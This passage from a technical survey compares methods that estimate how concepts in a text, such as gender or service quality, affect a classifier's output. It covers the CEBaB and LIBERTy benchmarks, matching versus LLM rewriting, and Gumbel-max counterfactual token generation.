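TV(a, o) ≤ TV(t, a) + TV(t, o)

and therefore

|TV(t, o) − TV(a, o)| ≤ TV(t, a)

The left side of the last line is the gap between the true and estimated effects, and the right side is the disagreement used for sorting. If every text in a subset has a disagreement of at most 0.1, every estimated effect in that subset must be within 0.1 of the true effect, no matter which method produced it.

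This also puts a floor under the correlation. Let δ be the largest disagreement in a subset and s the standard deviation of its true effects. As long as δ is smaller than s,

correlation ≥ √(1 − (δ/s)²)

With δ = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the correlation is at least 0.87. The slope is between 0.5 and 1.5, and it will be close to 1 if the errors are unrelated to the true effects.

Even worthless stand-ins can pass such a check. In the invented example below, a two-class model gives each text a probability of joy, so total variation is the absolute difference between two probabilities. The rows are sorted by disagreement.

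| Original | True counterfactual | Stand-in | True effect | Estimated effect | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Over all six texts, the correlation between the true and estimated effects is −0.34. Over the three with the lowest disagreement, it is 0.96 and the slope is exactly 1. The stand-ins for those three texts happened to give estimates close to the true effects, which a user could not have anticipated.

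The floor disappears once the largest disagreement exceeds the spread of the true effects, so the results for the larger subsets may contain some real evidence. To find out how much, one could repeat the procedure with a randomly chosen text of the other gender as the stand-in and see how quickly the correlation falls. Without that comparison, the correlation for the whole test set is the most informative because it involves no selection, and it is below 0.5. Even unrelated texts can produce a positive correlation, since both effects share the original output as their baseline, so this result is weak support for using CFRs on single texts.

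Even if two-thirds of the estimates are good, a user can't tell which ones without the true counterfactuals, and a user who had those wouldn't need CFRs. A more useful test would sort the texts by something that can be measured without them, such as how much the output changes when the edit sets gender to the value it already has. The true counterfactuals could then show whether the texts ranked as reliable have smaller errors.

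## Tests against counterfactuals written by people

Templates make exact counterfactuals possible, but a classifier may treat "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" differently from anything people write. For real texts, researchers have used human-edited versions as the reference. CEBaB, the dataset behind the lobster example, is the main collection of such edits. In 2023, Gat and colleagues called it the only established benchmark for causal explanation methods.

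### Reviews, edits and ratings

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers 25 cents per edit to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. A worker might be asked to make the food sound bad, or to remove any sign of what the diner thought of it, so each concept can be positive, negative or unknown. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it a rating from 1 to 5 stars.

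The tests use edit pairs. Each pair is two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. A pair is either an original and an edit or two edits. The food concept has the most pairs (3,505) and noise has the fewest (1,613). For 99% of the edits, most of the five labels matched the editing goal.

These pairs can be used to measure a concept's effect on both the human ratings and a model's predictions. Changing service from negative to positive raises the human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raises the predictions of a BERT classifier by 1.42 stars. For ambiance, the effects are 0.93 and 1.27. The two are much closer for food (1.84 and 1.90) and noise (0.72 and 0.75). Abraham and colleagues consider the model's effects well aligned with the human ones, but for service the model's effect is 45% larger. A method that explains the model should estimate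 the effect of service at 1.42 stars, since 0.98 is the effect on the human ratings.

Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers on only one text from each group of related texts, so that a classifier couldn't learn the effects by comparing an original with its edits. They also moved every group containing a text without a majority label into the training data. The test texts are therefore ones people mostly agreed on, so errors on ordinary reviews could be higher.

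### A simple baseline against established methods

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test six published explanation methods and their own baseline, Approx, which randomly picks a real review with the right predicted concept labels. None of the published methods clearly beat Approx. INLP, which erases a concept from the representation, tied with the best method on cosine distance. The S-learner, which predicts the model's output from concept labels, was the only other method to match the best score on any measure.

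The comparison was uneven because the methods used different information. Approx and the S-learner used the old and new values of the changed concept, plus predicted labels for the other concepts. CONEXP, the difference between group averages, used only the old and new values. INLP and CausaLM can only remove a concept, so changes from negative to positive were not a fair test of them.

Approx was also not very accurate. When Gat and colleagues ran it on a BERT classifier with five possible star ratings, its average L2 distance from the reference effects was 0.81. If a classifier always put all its probability on one rating, the distance would be 0 when the matched review and the human edit got the same rating and 1.41 when they didn't, so an average of 0.81 would mean different ratings for 57% of texts. Real classifiers are less certain, so this comparison is rough, but an auditor could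 hardly rely on such estimates for single reviews.

### Rewriting and averaging

Gat and colleagues then compared rewriting with several kinds of matching. They explained five models: BERT, its relatives DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The errors below are means of the cosine distance, L2 distance and norm difference over 24 concept changes and all five models.

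| Method | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

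Rewriting was clearly better than matching for every explained model. With three examples in the prompt, rewriting had an L2 distance of 0.45 on BERT. By the rough guide above, the rewrite and the human edit would get different star ratings for about a third of texts, compared with 57% for Approx. On Llama-2, a much larger model, the distance was lower, at 0.33.

Averaging over ten texts reduced the error of every method. Random matching with ten texts even had a lower error than a single Approx match (0.54 against 0.58). Much of the error of a single match therefore comes from the peculiarities of that one review. Averaging helped rewriting with examples much less, reducing its error from 0.30 to 0.28. The remaining error must come mostly from mistakes that all ten rewrites share or from peculiarities of the human edit they are compared with.

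The supply of candidates also limited matching. Gat and colleagues had roughly 730 reviews to choose from, and for some changes far fewer had the required value. When they added the human edits to the candidates, the error of their trained encoder fell from 0.52 to 0.09. They suggest that the encoder is therefore potentially the best explainer, but concede that nobody would have such candidates in practice. The result shows that the encoder recognises a very good match when one exists. But the human edit is also the reference, so selecting it gives an error of zero by definition.

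### What the proxy models learned from

Before this, Wu and colleagues had tested their causal proxy models, which learn to predict the explained model's output when a concept changes. On BERT, the version that marks the change with a special symbol had an L2 distance of 0.45 when trained on human-edited pairs and 0.63 when trained on pairs of matched reviews. The best earlier result for any method was 0.74.

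Wu and colleagues also gave the same two kinds of pairs to other methods. These are the L2 distances for an LSTM, an older type of neural network:

| Method | With matched reviews | With human edits |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting with GPT-3 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Proxy whose internal state is overwritten | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Training the S-learner on the additional texts as ordinary data barely improved it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' advantage comes from training on counterfactual pairs rather than from more data. GPT-3 received the pairs as examples in its prompt. With matched reviews as examples, it did worse than the S-learner, probably because each example paired a review with a different diner's review instead of an edited version of the same one. With human edits as examples, it did better than this version of the proxy. On other models, Wu and colleagues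 generally found that their best proxy did slightly better than GPT-3.

A proxy can also replace the model it explains. The LSTM proxy trained on human edits rated reviews about as well as the original model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.59 against 0.60. When Wu and colleagues used the proxy to predict its own outputs on the human edits instead of the original model's, the L2 distance fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Someone who can choose which model to deploy would therefore get more accurate explanations by deploying the proxy, but an auditor of an existing model can't make that switch.

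### A second dataset, written by GPT-4

Gat and colleagues built a new dataset to check their conclusions on another task, because no comparable one existed. They used tweets that people had labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral towards abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism or Hillary Clinton. The concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to suit an invented writer, such as a teenage girl, and then wrote a counterfactual for each possible change to the 500 test tweets. The matching methods could use only tweets about other subjects, which made good matches harder to find.

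Rewriting with ChatGPT again had the lowest mean error, 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for random matching. But Gat and colleagues caution that a language model, GPT-4, wrote the reference texts. ChatGPT comes from the same developer and may produce similar text.

In one of their examples, a teenage girl's tweet about feminism begins "OMG, like". GPT-4's counterfactual for a farmer begins with "Gosh" and moves the scene to "out in the fields". It conveys the job through a stereotype and removes some of the slang that indicated the writer's age. If ChatGPT makes similar changes, the two counterfactuals will agree, even though neither isolates the effect of the job.

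The estimates were also less accurate in direction than the mean error suggests. One of the two explained models was trained on stance labels assigned by GPT-4, and the writer's characteristics had little effect on its outputs. For this model, rewriting had a low L2 distance (0.22), but its cosine distance was 0.74, not much better than the 0.85 for a random tweet. The estimates correctly indicated that the effects were small but often got their direction wrong.

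### Accurate averages and inaccurate individual effects

Lemberger and Saillenfest used CEBaB to compare Approx with their counterfactual representations (CFRs). They explained a linear classifier built on a BERT model that they had first trained to predict star ratings. These are the average effects, in stars, of changing each concept from negative to positive:

| Concept | Human edits | Approx | CFR |
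|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 1.46 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest describe the CFR estimates as well aligned with the reference. The estimates have the right sign and roughly the right order, but they are off by 0.42 stars on average, compared with 0.08 for Approx. For service, the CFRs overestimate the effect by about half.

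Confounding, which CFRs don't correct for, would explain the three overestimates but not the underestimate for noise. Approx reduces confounding by matching on the other concepts.

CFRs did better when the new value was "unknown". Over the eight changes of this kind, their average error was 0.15 stars, against 0.22 for Approx, and they were closer to the reference on six of the eight. This depended on treating "unknown" as a third value of the concept. In a second version, Lemberger and Saillenfest erased the concept instead, and the average error rose to 0.26. For example, when editors removed service from positive reviews, the rating fell by 0.42 stars. The estimated drop was 0.37 with "unknown" as a third value and 1.02 with erasure.

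For individual reviews, the ranking of Approx and CFRs depends on the measure. The errors below are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Approx | CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.83 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.03) |
| Norm difference | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.41 (0.04) |
| L2 distance | 0.81 (0.14) | 0.71 (0.10) |

Lemberger and Saillenfest conclude that CFRs give the better overall estimate of individual effects, but the evidence is mixed. If the runs are independent, the difference in L2 distance is just under two standard errors. CFRs are worse at estimating direction, by a smaller but more consistent margin of about three standard errors. Their clearest advantage is in estimating the size of an effect.

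A method can estimate individual effects better and average effects worse because the two depend on different errors. The differences between two diners' reviews add a large random error to each Approx estimate, but these errors mostly average out. CFRs should have smaller random errors, but confounding pushes many of their estimates in the same direction.

For the change in service, the average errors are 0.10 stars for Approx and 0.66 for CFRs. Suppose, for illustration, that the random errors have standard deviations of 1 star for Approx and 0.5 stars for CFRs. The typical (root-mean-square) error on a single review would then be smaller for CFRs, at √(0.66² + 0.5²) = 0.83, than for Approx, at √(0.10² + 1²) = 1.00. Averaging over 100 reviews divides the random part by ten, so the error would be much smaller for Approx, at 0.14, than for CFRs, at 0.66.

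This also means that a single match is a weak baseline. In Gat and colleagues' experiments, averaging ten Approx matches lowered the L2 distance on BERT from 0.81 to 0.68, a larger improvement than CFRs offer here. Lemberger and Saillenfest compared CFRs with only one match per review, and their matches relied on a concept classifier with an average accuracy of 68%. If its errors on the four concepts were independent, it would label all four correctly for about 21% of reviews.

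The weak concept classifier is probably not the only difference between the studies. Gat and colleagues report a cosine distance of 0.62 on BERT even for randomly chosen reviews with the new concept value, well below the 0.83 that Lemberger and Saillenfest found for Approx. The two studies explained different classifiers, so their errors aren't directly comparable.

### How good a reference is a human edit?

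All these errors are measured against the effect of a human edit, which is itself an approximation. A worker asked to make the waiter in a review friendly will usually change a few words about the waiter, but a diner who had actually met a friendly waiter might not have mentioned the service at all.

Some edits also change more than they should. In one pair from a random sample that Abraham and colleagues published, a worker was supposed to remove the diner's opinion of the ambiance from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" but wrote "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" This reverses the verdict on the whole visit and raises the majority rating from 1 star to 5, whereas removing a negative opinion of the ambiance raises the rating by 0.91 stars on average. Another worker changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the noise but drops the remark about the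 hotel.

The label check doesn't catch such cases. Most workers agreed that the second Shorebreak sentence doesn't reveal the ambiance, so it counts as a successful edit. The 99% agreement shows that workers almost always achieved the intended label, but it isn't evidence about features that nobody labelled, such as price, tone or the overall verdict. When both texts in a pair are edits, accidental changes by two workers can affect the reference.

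For individual effects, random flaws of this kind would give even a perfect method some error. The 176 double edits mentioned earlier could be used to estimate that error, by treating one worker's edit as the stand-in for the other's and scoring it like the automatic methods. If the two workers' edits differed by about 0.30, rewriting with ChatGPT would already be as good as this reference can measure. Gat and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's 0.30 error comes from the rewrites.

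A method could also achieve a low error by imitating crowdworkers. The best method in Gat and colleagues' table was T5, a small language model trained on CEBaB's human edits, which beat the far larger ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues' proxies also did much better with human edits than with matched reviews. Human edits may be closer to the true counterfactuals, but a model trained on them could also learn how these workers tend to edit. The same worker's edits can appear in both the training and test data. Abraham and colleagues found that a worker's identity had negligible predictive power in their classification experiments. This makes individual quirks a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out habits the workers shared.

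The task is also easy for rewriting methods. The reviews are short, and in the assumed causal graph none of the four concepts affects another, so the direct and total effects are the same and "change this and keep the rest" is always the right instruction. Toker and colleagues criticise CEBaB for its simple texts and graph and for relying on human approximations. On their own benchmark, which has more complicated graphs, a matching method does best overall.

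### Newer models and newer uses

The models explained in these tests are old, the newest being Llama-2 from 2023. The rewriters were GPT-3, T5 and ChatGPT. Recent studies have used CEBaB for tasks that don't compare estimated concept effects with the effects of human edits. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 1,713 of the reviews for a rating-prediction task in which GPT-4 proposes and measures the concepts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses the concept labels for a reasoning task, finding the most common label in a review.

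*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains newer models (Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b) on other data, including film reviews and synthetic descriptions of patients' symptoms. Each model rewrites texts to change how strongly a concept points to a particular answer, then labels the concepts in the result. The researchers keep a rewrite only if the intended label changed and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. This filter could remove some of the faulty rewrites that the CEBaB tests left in, but the same model writes and judges the text, and no human edits are used to check it.

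The CEBaB tests of rewriting and matching would be easy to repeat with current models, because both methods need only the explained model's outputs. But the results for rewriting would be harder to interpret than in 2023. The human edits have been public since 2022, so a current language model may have been trained on them and could reproduce them from memory.

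## Tests against counterfactuals generated from a known causal model

A worker who edits a review has to guess what a different diner would have written. Toker and colleagues avoid this guess in their benchmark, LIBERTy. Equations determine the facts about an invented person, and the language model GPT-4o turns those facts into a text. Toker and colleagues record every source of noise, so they can change one concept and rerun the process with the same noise to get the counterfactual text.

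### One CV with the gender changed

In the CV dataset, the equation for education is

education = 0.4 · (race + age + gender) + ε, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

Education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race and age group also have numerical codes. The other equations have the same form. The table shows what happens to an invented applicant, a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44 (race 1, age 1), when her gender changes and all the noise stays the same.

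| Variable | Value before rounding | Noise ε | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 · (race + age + gender) + ε | 0.5 | 1.3, bachelor's | 1.7, master's |
| Experience | 0.5 · age + 0.3 · education + ε | 0.1 | 0.9, 6–10 years | 1.2, 6–10 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 · education + 0.25 · age + ε | 0.2 | 0.9, medium | 1.35, medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 · education + 0.3 · status + ε | −0.3 | 0.2, no | 0.4, no |
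| Certificates | 0.15 · (education + experience) + ε | 0.1 | 0.4, no | 0.55, yes |
| Hiring label | 0.3 · (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + ε | −0.2 | 0.4, not recommended | 1.0, potential hire |

GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values. Its prompt also contains a persona, with details such as the applicant's reason for choosing the profession, and a template based on a real personal statement. The man's version uses the same persona and template. The two statements therefore differ in gender, education and certificates, and the difference between a model's outputs on them is the total effect of gender for this applicant.

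No method could reliably predict this counterfactual from the woman's statement. Her bachelor's degree shows only that ε was between −0.3 and 0.7, and as a man she would have a master's only if ε was at least 0.3. In the benchmark, this ε has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so someone who knew all the equations could only put the chance of a master's at about 45%. Toker and colleagues see substantial room for improvement in the errors they report, but even an ideal method would have some of that error.

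### Datasets, models and methods

LIBERTy has three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with human resources | No, verbal or physical violence | 7 | 1,317 |
| Disease | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 | 932 |
| CV | A personal statement | Three levels of applicant quality | 8 | 998 |

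The texts average more than 300 words. The causal direction is reversed in the disease data, where the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen2.5 model on 1,500 texts per dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o only instructions.

The tests covered eight explanation methods. One has Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the text. Five use matching and average over the three closest texts. Of these five, Approx and ConVecs compare predicted concepts, and the other three compare embeddings, taken from an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, from DeBERTa as released, or from a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label. The last two are LEACE, which erases a concept from the representation, and ConceptShap, which scores each concept's contribution to a model's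 performance and can only rank concepts for a whole dataset.

### Results for single texts

The effect error below is the mean of cosine distance, L2 distance and norm difference, averaged over the explained models.

| Method | Order-faithfulness | Error | Violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
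| Approx | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Matching, DeBERTa as released | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewriting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.46 | 0.65 | not tested | 0.65 | not tested |

Rewriting clearly beat matching on CEBaB's human edits, but here it has a higher average error than every matching method. Its order-faithfulness is about what random guessing would give. For Llama on the disease posts, it is only 0.10, which wrong rankings alone can hardly explain. Ties could also lower the score. If the rewrites usually left Llama's output unchanged, the estimated effects of two concept changes would both be zero, so their difference would have no sign to match.

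LEACE's result covers only the disease posts and the three fine-tuned models. On the same posts and models, the average error is 0.59 for rewriting and 0.29 for matching with the fine-tuned encoder. Toker and colleagues chose this dataset because a symptom can be absent. They also describe fitting the erasure to the model's final layer and applying it at the embedding layer, where the tokens enter the model. If they did this, the edit was not guaranteed to erase the concept, and the result is weak evidence about LEACE.

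### Rankings of concepts and sensitivity to them

Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their average effects across each dataset and counted how many pairs each method put in the right order. Averaged over the datasets, matching with the fine-tuned encoder ordered about 84% of pairs correctly, ConVecs 82%, rewriting 62% and ConceptShap 41%. Rewriting did much better on the violence interviews, ordering 77% of pairs correctly, close to Approx's 78%. Even the best method made important mistakes, such as leaving the nurse's department out of the top three concepts when explaining Qwen on these interviews, although it had the second-largest true effect.

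The true counterfactuals also show how much a concept changes each model's output. Each score below is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, averaged over texts. The last column gives the concept's effect on the label in the causal model's equations.

| Concept | DeBERTa | GPT-4o | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CV | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Age, CV | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
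| Race, CV | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender, violence | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Age, violence | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Race, violence | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested, and on the violence interviews it reacts to race more strongly than any other model they tested. On CVs it also reacts weakly to certificates (0.23) and volunteering (0.25), which developers have no obvious reason to suppress. The scores may also be low because GPT-4o never trained on these datasets and so could not learn the equations that generated them.

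The scores also don't show whether GPT-4o reacts to gender itself. Under the equations, changing an applicant's gender changes the education level in about 39% of cases. GPT-4o's score for education is 0.68, so changes in education could account for its entire gender score of 0.21. Measuring the direct effect of gender would require pairs in which education stays fixed.

### Why rewriting lost

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of reference counterfactuals used. People and language models both make small edits to the text, so language models have an advantage when the references are human edits. In LIBERTy, the estimate has to reflect the process that generated the text, which the rewriting model has never seen. Matched texts already reflect that process because they come from it.

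Rewriting makes errors because the prompt lists the concepts that the change may affect but not the equations that determine their new values, so Gemini has to estimate those values. Approx and ConVecs don't account for these effects, since they are designed to match every other concept, yet they still have lower errors.

The disease posts test more directly whether rewriting fails mainly because Gemini predicts downstream changes wrongly. Five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, so the right edit is usually to change one and keep the rest. If wrong predictions were the main problem, rewriting should do best on these posts, but it does worst. The prompts may explain this. The method instructs Gemini to preserve the causes of the concept it changes, and the cause of a symptom is the disease. If the prompts for these posts followed that rule, Gemini may have written texts that still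 suggested the original diagnosis.

Matching might also have an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o wrote both the matched texts and the reference texts. This can't fully explain how well matching does, since all the matching methods choose from the same GPT-4o texts, yet their errors range from 0.34 to 0.51. On the violence interviews, the two methods with general-purpose encoders do worse than rewriting. A shared writing style may still help matching, and having GPT-4o do the rewriting would show how much.

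The matching encoder's resemblance to the explained models matters more. The best method's encoder is a DeBERTa fine-tuned on the label, as is one of the explained models.

| Explained model | Matching, fine-tuned encoder | ConVecs | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

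Matching's lead over rewriting shrinks from 0.34 for DeBERTa to 0.10 for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, matching has the lower error on the violence interviews (0.46 against 0.52), but rewriting has the lower error on CVs (0.43 against 0.50). These differences roughly cancel, so the overall lead for GPT-4o comes entirely from the disease posts.

The fine-tuned encoder's strong results are also puzzling. An encoder trained to predict the label should place texts with the same predicted label close together. The closest interview with a nurse of the other gender would then tend to get the same prediction as the original, making the estimated effect nearly zero. But for DeBERTa on these interviews, estimates of zero would have an error of at least about 0.28, and the method's error is 0.11, so its estimates can't all be nearly zero. Toker and colleagues credit representations adapted to the task, but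 that doesn't explain why matching on them avoids this problem. Until someone replicates the result, ConVecs and Approx are better evidence for matching than the fine-tuned encoder.

These two methods also have an easier task than on CEBaB. GPT-4o's instructions require it to mention every concept value, including the applicant's socioeconomic status, which real CVs seldom state. Many statements open with the applicant's age, race and gender. The concept classifiers are right 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 68% in Lemberger and Saillenfest's test on restaurant reviews.

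Besides their references, the two benchmarks differ in their explained models, rewriting models and kinds of text. To isolate the effect of the reference, one could have people edit LIBERTy's texts, then score the same methods against both these edits and the generated counterfactuals. If rewriting scored best against the human edits but not against the generated counterfactuals, that would strongly support the explanation by Toker and colleagues.

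### What else changes in the generated text

The equations determine the concept values, but GPT-4o generates everything else in the text. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium. The original describes someone who persevered despite a low socioeconomic background. In the counterfactual, the applicant has also led teams and increased client engagement, neither of which the original mentions. A hiring model could rate the applicant higher for these achievements, and the benchmark would count the increase as an effect of socioeconomic status.

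This is correct by the benchmark's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. But an auditor who asks about socioeconomic status probably doesn't want to include achievements that GPT-4o happened to add. A rewrite that replaced only the phrase about the applicant's background might answer the auditor's question better but score worse.

Toker and colleagues had 13 people check samples of the texts. The reviewers rated pairs of texts 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in parallel worlds. They could find or infer 94% of the concept values overall, but only 85% in the CVs. When a value is missing from the text, the reference effect understates the effect the concept would have if the text expressed it.

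### Why random decoding breaks the pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampler normally draws one at random. If nobody records these draws, generating the counterfactual requires new ones, and the two texts can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so there are no draws to record. But the texts are then generic and repetitive, so Toker and colleagues add personas and templates.

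The alternative is to keep the randomness and reuse it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that separates the noise from the probabilities:

next token = the token v with the largest log p(v) + g(v)

Each g(v) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which one can produce as −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. The trick selects each token with exactly the probability p(v). Suppose a model is choosing an occupation for a biography, and a change from a man to a woman alters the probabilities:

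| Word | Probability, man | Probability, woman | Noise | Total, man | Total, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| nurse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.59 |
| teacher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

With this noise, the surgeon becomes a nurse. If the noise for "teacher" had been 1.5, its total would have been −0.11, and both biographies would have been about a teacher. Drawing new noise for the woman would have produced a teacher only 20% of the time.

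If a model resumes in the middle of a text and the sampler restarts with the same random seed, the sampler supplies the noise originally used for the first token. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every step. They changed one token in each answer to a set of 2,000 questions and had two small language models rewrite the rest. The continuations were closer to the originals with the stored noise than with new noise.

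They also used the method to measure the effect of sex on the incomes that Llama 3 gives fictional people. To find the direct effect, they changed a person's sex, held attributes such as occupation fixed, and regenerated only the income. To find the total effect, they also let the model regenerate the attributes through which sex could affect income. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and the total effects varied more than the direct ones. The median incomes of the original men and women were identical, so comparing medians would not have revealed these changes.

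### Recovering noise that nobody recorded

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* deals with texts for which the noise is unknown. This is Pearl's abduction step, carried out token by token:

1. Draw a total for the token that appears in the text from the Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw totals for all other tokens from Gumbel distributions shifted by their log probabilities, and cut them off so that none exceeds the first total.
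3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total. The remainder is its noise.

The recovered noise reproduces the observed text exactly. Many sets of noise would do this, so repeating the procedure can give a different counterfactual. Averaging a model's outputs over several counterfactuals estimates the expectation in the definition of the individual effect.

The method can replay a text after a change to the model as well as after a change to the prompt. In one experiment, an edit to GPT2-XL was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Of 75 replayed sentences about the museum, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum was originally credited to Bernard le Gendre in 1308, but after the edit it was credited to Pope Hadrian in 1108. With fresh sampling, it would have been unclear whether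 the edit or chance had caused such a change.

The counterfactual also depends on which sampler we assume. Another common sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. It gives every token the same probability as the Gumbel version does, but its counterfactuals depend on the order of the tokens. Suppose the order is surgeon, nurse, teacher, and the random number is 0.75. With the man's probabilities from the table, he is a nurse. If the woman's probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, she would be a teacher, even though "nurse" gained more than "teacher" in both absolute and relative terms.

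Gumbel-max rules this out, because it can only replace a token with one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* proves that no other noise distribution guarantees this stability if the sampler adds independent, identically distributed noise to the scores and takes the maximum. Other kinds of sampler can be equally stable, though, and observed texts can't show which sampler is right. When the texts come from one's own model, the sampler is known, because one can choose it and record its noise.

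### What replaying the noise preserves

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing noise favours the same tokens, whatever they mean in the new context. In their example, an agent in a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely, although the agent's earlier choice was cautious.

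Their alternative infers the noise behind a chosen feature of the text, such as caution or occupation, instead of the noise behind each token. They tested it on 250 biographies after editing GPT-2 XL to change men into women. The most likely occupation changed in 40% of cases with replayed token noise and in 4% with their method. But they had set the method to track occupation, so a low rate was expected. If the model associates gender with occupation, some of those changes are part of the total effect, and suppressing them brings the estimate closer to the direct effect.

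Changes in length cause another problem because the methods store noise by position. If the counterfactual gains a word, every later word receives noise stored for its neighbour, so the noise no longer keeps the rest of the text close to the original. This matters more for a 300-word CV than for a one-word answer.

A text written by a person has no sampling noise to recover. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) treat a student's summary as if a language model had written it, infer the noise that would have produced it, and reuse that noise with a prompt that asks for a different score. They multiply the noise by an adjustable factor to control how closely the new text follows the student's. On one of two datasets, their texts were more similar to the originals and closer to the requested scores than those of three other methods. On the other, their texts matched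 the requested scores far better, but one other method's texts were more similar to the originals (0.50 against 0.39, where 1 means identical).

Those texts are meant as examples for students, so similarity is a reasonable goal. Their accuracy as estimates of what the student would have written depends on how well the language model describes the student. Any factor other than 1 also departs from Pearl's definition, which requires the same noise in both worlds.

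## Correcting for unintended changes in rewritten texts

A language model that rewrites a text to change one concept usually makes other changes too, and these bias the estimate if the explained model responds to them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) try to cancel these changes by rewriting each text twice.

Reber and colleagues study reward models, which score a language model's responses to prompts. Developers train language models to earn high scores, so a reward model that favors length can produce a long-winded language model. Rewriting each response avoids the confounding that comes from comparing long responses with short ones, but it can also change other features of the text. GPT-4o, which they used for rewriting, nearly always corrects typos, regardless of the instruction. If it turns a negative review full of typos into a positive one, the change in score also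 includes the effect of the corrected spelling.

### Rewriting twice

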